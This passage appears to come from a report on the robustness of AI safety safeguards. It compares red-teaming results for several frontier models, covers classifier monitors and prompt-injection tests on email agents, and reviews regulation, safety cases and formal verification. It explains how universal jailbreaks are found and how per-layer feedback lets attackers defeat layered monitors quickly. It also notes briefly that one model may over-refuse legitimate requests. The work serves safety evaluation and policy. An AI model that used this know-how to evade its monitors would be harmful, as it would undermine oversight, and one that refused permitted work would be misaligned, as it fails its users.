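Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. The rating therefore measures how much danger a jailbreak adds at a given moment, and it can fall because other companies' models have improved, even if no one has repaired the safeguards.

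If the Amazon report showed no capability gain, as Anthropic says, it would probably score CJS-0 on the scale. That follows from the rules, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which drafted them after making the same argument in its own defence. The scale lets companies and governments disagree about specific questions, such as whether weaker models can match a result, but it still leaves room for judgement. For instance, a secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability, though nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't found it too.

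### GPT-5.6 Sol and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a similar set of layers. Classifiers monitor GPT-5.6 Sol's activations while it writes and pause the reply if it seems about to become harmful. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a second model, the "safety reasoner", which decides whether to block them. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. The combined monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the biological cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

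OpenAI argues that a monitor that misses a fifth of difficult cyber cases can still hinder a determined attacker. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI says the effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs a new jailbreak. If an attack takes 50 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, all 50 will get past only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

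This calculation assumes that one blocked step ends the attack. If the attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, completing 50 steps takes only about 56 attempts on average. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI noticing the blocked attempts and suspending the account. It also fails against a universal jailbreak, which works at every step, so OpenAI concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks.

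The automated part of that testing took 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure the best universal jailbreak it found. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

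Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent to search for vulnerabilities and develop exploits. They also did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

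Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 Sol knowing that its safeguards were not truly robust. It acknowledges that safeguards are not truly robust to jailbreaks in general, and bases its case for release on making jailbreaks slow to find, watching for them in use and repairing the safeguards quickly.

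### FAR.AI's test

Less than a week after the system card appeared, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the released model and found no universal jailbreak (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team included Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier worked on the attacks against KataGo.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried these on each model through the programming interface that any customer can use.

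The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, each attack was first tried on 8 requests in a field. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 more, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

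| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Both are statistical lower limits, so the true costs could be far higher. For Grok 4.5, the estimate is lower still in the cyber field alone, at $24. FAR.AI argues that public safety depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models, because an attacker refused by one model can move to another.

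The differences between the models are too large to be an accident of the method, but a result of zero does not rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, 1,000 random attacks without a success mean that at most about 0.3 per cent of such attacks work. If the sample was representative, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

The automatic graders were also strict. When people checked a sample of replies, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a method that worked every time would score about 76 per cent, barely enough to count as universal. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, since hundreds of attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did reach that threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but they do not think this changes the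 ranking.

### How both results can be right

The two teams tested GPT-5.6 Sol in very different ways.

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Safety reasoner's chain of thought, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | What any paying customer gets |
| Attacks | Developed against this system over several rounds | 1,500 fixed in advance |
| Tasks | Cyber requests, including long tasks for agents | Chat requests in five fields |
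| Version | Before launch, between rounds of repairs | Released version, in the week of 13 July |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round | None found |

The institute showed that universal jailbreaks existed, and FAR.AI showed that none of the 1,500 attacks it tested was one. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's replies, because these cost much more to run. The study of twelve language-model defences had already shown that such adjustments can matter a great deal. Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard, since a model that fails it is easy to break but one that passes may still be vulnerable.

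When a system has several layers, feedback from each one can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose three layers each independently stop 99 per cent of random attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million tries. If the attacker can see each layer's response separately, and can adjust the attempt for one layer without spoiling it for the others, about 100 tries per layer are enough, or 300 in total. Real safeguards don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the institute's access had a similar effect, because the institute could see which attempts the classifiers had flagged and how the safety reasoner had reached its decisions.

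The repairs may also have contributed. By mid-July OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that all its earlier testers had found, so FAR.AI's attacks might have done better against an earlier version.

GPT-5.5, the previous model, also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

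The institute's result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is not truly robust, no matter how many other attacks fail. FAR.AI's result is more useful for estimating what someone without special access or much skill could do with methods from public forums. Most would-be attackers probably fit that description, but the most dangerous ones may not. People without special access could also probably use a jailbreak if it leaked, since the access is needed only to find it.

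Claude Fable 5 looks better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this evidence, because the institute also helped test it and no tester had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. Anthropic has not said how much access the institute had, or how many of the thousands of hours of testing were the institute's, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the models rather than the testing.

### Time and cost as measures

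The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

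That is a real improvement, but from a very low level. Forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours, or one working day. The institute also limits the finding to certain models and kinds of request. Its later results for cybersecurity were six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol. These don't suggest another 40-fold rise, though they concern a different field and the testers' access may have differed.

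Time to break has some advantages over a verdict of "broken" or "not broken". It can show progress between models that all eventually fail, and it helps a company estimate how quickly it must notice and respond to an attack. But the figure depends on who is attacking and what they can see. An expert who has broken five earlier versions starts with a good idea of where to look. A single measurement may also be too high or too low by chance, as the two tests of Constitutional Classifiers illustrate.

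FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same attacks and a computer does the searching. But they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues recommend the figures for comparing models, not as real prices. The cheapest way to break GPT-5.6 Sol may also be something other than a random combination of known tricks. If an expert can break it in a day by other means, the $14,000 figure overstates the protection.

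Both measures cover only the search. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, using it again costs almost nothing until the company blocks it, so the harm also depends on how long it stays open. (How developers turn an attacker's effort into an estimate of risk is a matter for the next section.)

### Safeguards on the next models

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI later published results for more fields and for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the share of fixed jailbreak attempts that each model resisted.

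| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

These figures appear to measure the models alone, without the classifiers around them, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 did. FAR.AI attacked the whole system, which would explain why its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack seems to contradict the column for that model. If so, the classifiers provided most of the protection in GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra refuses most of these requests without them.

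A score as low as 5.8 per cent suggests that OpenAI built the biology test largely from attacks that worked on earlier models. New models tend to do well on such tests. OpenAI also reports better results for the whole GPT-6 family against attackers who adapt over several turns, which is stronger evidence. It cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may be due to the model refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

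GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The success rate of cyber jailbreaks against the model fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but each success could now do more damage. OpenAI therefore restricts the most advanced cyber abilities to approved users and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

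OpenAI also tested "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that work continuously and read their users' email. In 100 simulated runs, an automated attacker sent them 16,600 emails containing prompt injections, and none succeeded. Emails in the same run are not independent trials, so the rule of three applies to the 100 runs. It puts an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the success rate per run, and only for this attacker. In a second test the attacker revised its emails after seeing how the agent had responded, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. Human red-teamers did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and retested some of the scenarios, but says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, which are hard to exploit and often hard to reproduce.

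## What laws and safety proposals ask developers to show before release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol knowing that skilled testers could still break its safeguards. Whether developers should be allowed to do that depends on what they must show before release. European Union and California laws mostly require tests and reports. Some researchers want developers to show that breaking the safeguards takes enough effort to keep the remaining risk below a set limit, while others want a mathematical guarantee.

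### Tests and reports

| Rule | Who it covers | Result it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | An "appropriate" level of robustness | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most advanced general-purpose models | No fixed level, but developers must run and document adversarial tests | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
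| EU code of practice | Developers of those models who sign it | Risk that is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Compliance with the developer's own published framework | In effect since January 2026 |

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to requiring robustness itself. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It sets no numerical thresholds, but requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

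The Act also uses the word "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary separates resilience to errors and faults from cybersecurity, which includes protection against adversarial examples. The relevant passage, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" but doesn't specify a threat model, so a developer could claim to comply without saying which attacks its system withstands. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, and hope their analysis will help the people who write the technical standards.

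The EU has postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and took effect three days later.

For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. *Recital 114* says they should do this before the model first goes on the market, using their own staff or outside testers. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, but the article doesn't say by how much. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or recall it (EU Artificial Intelligence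 Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The omnibus did not delay these powers (ComplexDiscovery).

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. It asks each developer to write a safety framework that states which risks the developer considers acceptable and why. Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they meet its criteria. If they don't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

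The code also requires testers to match the capabilities of likely misusers, for example in their tools, prompts and computing power, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Without such a rule, a developer could satisfy a duty to test by using a weak attack. The code also requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can do without them only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

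California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

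SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. A developer that knows of a universal jailbreak could still release the model if its own framework allows it. It wouldn't have to report the jailbreak as a "critical safety incident" unless somebody used it to cause serious harm. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "our tests found no universal jailbreak" can be true even if the tests were poor. A California State Assembly analysis calls the law's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

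### Measuring the attacker's effort

A safety case goes further than a test report because it has to explain why the results show that the system is safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, design one for a chatbot that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It doesn't require safeguards that nobody can break. The developer has to show that breaking them takes so long that most novices give up:

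1. Experts write a representative set of the harmful requests that a novice would need answered.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get those answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each one takes. When a red-teamer does something that would get a real account banned, the developer adds the time needed to open another, which a separate team measures.
3. Experts estimate how many novices would make a serious attempt each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.
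4. The developer calculates how much the model adds to the expected damage, and releases it only if the result is below a threshold.
5. Red-teaming continues after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how likely a novice is to spend a time t on the attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after that time. The model's contribution is R with the protected model available minus R with no model at all.

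The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice with an unprotected model gets Q answers a day, and the safeguards add a total delay of E(r) to the first r answers. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress as before, but later.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Anyone who completes the preparations has a 10 per cent chance of success, and half of those still working give up every 30 days. The preparations take 300 days without AI and 60 days with an unprotected model, which the novice asks one question a day. The red team finds that the safeguards add two days per question, which brings the total to 180 days.

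| | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Unprotected model | 60 | 25% | $250 million |
| Protected model | 180 | 1.6% | $16 million |

The protected model adds about $15 million a year. If the threshold is $20 million, the developer may release it.

Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the delay. If the developer blocks it after one day, a novice who started that day saves two days, and the share who persist hardly changes. If the developer takes 30 days to block it, the novice gets 30 answers without delay and finishes in 120 days instead of 180. About 6 per cent would persist that long, four times as many as without the jailbreak.

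This calculation assumes that a novice can't benefit from more than one answer a day. Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed daily limit, because novices need time to act on each answer. But a novice who could plan all 60 questions in advance might ask them on the first day and save the answers. The developer's repair would then come too late, and that novice would pose the same risk as with an unprotected model.

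The most important assumption is that attackers won't get past the safeguards much faster than the red team did. If they need one day per question instead of two, the added damage rises from $15 million to about $62 million a year. Doubling the number of attempts only doubles the added damage. If half the novices give up every 60 days instead of every 30, the added damage rises even more, to about $94 million. But people's persistence is unlikely to change suddenly, whereas a published jailbreak can reduce the delay from months to almost nothing.

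The safety case still depends on how good the attackers in the test were. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula would give a much higher risk with the UK AI Security Institute's results than with FAR.AI's. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled red-teamers, paying them for each success and making sure they own no shares in the company. The red team should also be able to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. These steps make the estimate more credible, but they can't rule out a faster attack.

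Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a one-month repair deadline was short enough. They acknowledge that this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and that it doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer would need a separate argument about skilled groups.

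Despite these weaknesses, such a safety case would be more useful to a regulator than a list of test results, because it would show which estimates the release decision depends on and at what level of risk the developer has promised to restrict access. OpenAI made a less formal version of this argument for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider evidence from tests insufficient for the most dangerous systems, since testers can miss serious failures and hidden backdoors. They propose that developers of such systems provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

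- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proofs about the aircraft network ACAS Xu had specifications and a verifier but no world model, so they could not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. A guarantee that it does might use the specification that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The world model would have to cover the aircraft, its sensors and every way the other aircraft might fly, and the verifier would then check all the combinations.

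Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. A proof or a sound limit on the failure probability is at level 9.

The best argument for this approach is that a proof is easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, so people don't have to understand or trust the AI system that found the proof. Steve Omohundro, who helped write the paper, reported in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. As they predicted, AI systems now prove new research-level theorems, and they write the proofs in Lean, a language that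 lets a computer check every step.

Such tools can also verify programs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. His team used software to extract the network's method and rewrite it as ordinary code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not used in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He argues that selling artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them already is.

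Dalrymple and colleagues also point to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that mathematical models are valuable but weaker evidence for proof, because engineers use such models to estimate the risk of failure and then add a margin of safety.

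### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

Better theorem provers help with only one of the three parts. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but argues that the main obstacles are the world model and the specification.

Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of certain internal errors. They proved nothing about the atmosphere, the hardware or the landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

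Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that proves, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of a harmful use is below some limit. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation of a body would also have to start from detailed measurements of a real one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

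A chatbot's world model would have to include its users. To prove that a reply won't spread misinformation, the developer would have to predict who will read it and what they will do with it. The developer would also need a definition of misinformation that covers, for example, a real photograph with a misleading caption. Even simple specifications can be wrong, as one of the ten ACAS Xu properties was.

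Dickson also points out that a regulator who receives a proof about a chatbot can check the proof, but can't tell whether the company is running the same system on its servers. Any guarantee would therefore need continuing inspections as well as the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They argue that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. It can allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system is safe for all of it. However, the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

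They also argue that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, the guarantee is about 90 per cent, even though the proof has no errors. Somebody also has to justify ε. By the rule of three, supporting a value of one in a million by testing would take three million independent steps without an error.

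Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test report. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to make one attack work may not be accurate enough to support a guarantee, which has to cover every plan.

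The proponents' most convincing reply is that many useful guarantees are much narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Neither requires a simulation of the human body. But narrower guarantees also cover less, so a synthesiser that can't make a list of known pathogens may still make a new one.

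Some existing tools fit this narrower version. CORA can verify a small network together with the vehicle it controls, and CaMeL's policies are a specification for an AI agent's actions. Neither tool can prove that a chatbot's reply is harmless.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro says his own aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which means designing software and hardware that engineers can verify. One commenter agrees that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but doubts that anyone could prove it won't harm other systems. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the internet, and nobody can write a specification that covers every such bug.

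Verifying the database itself avoids this difficulty, because its engineers only have to specify what the database should do. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, verified software lowers the attacker's chance of success instead of increasing the time a jailbreak takes. It would therefore still help after someone had broken the model's safeguards, but only against attacks on the verified software.
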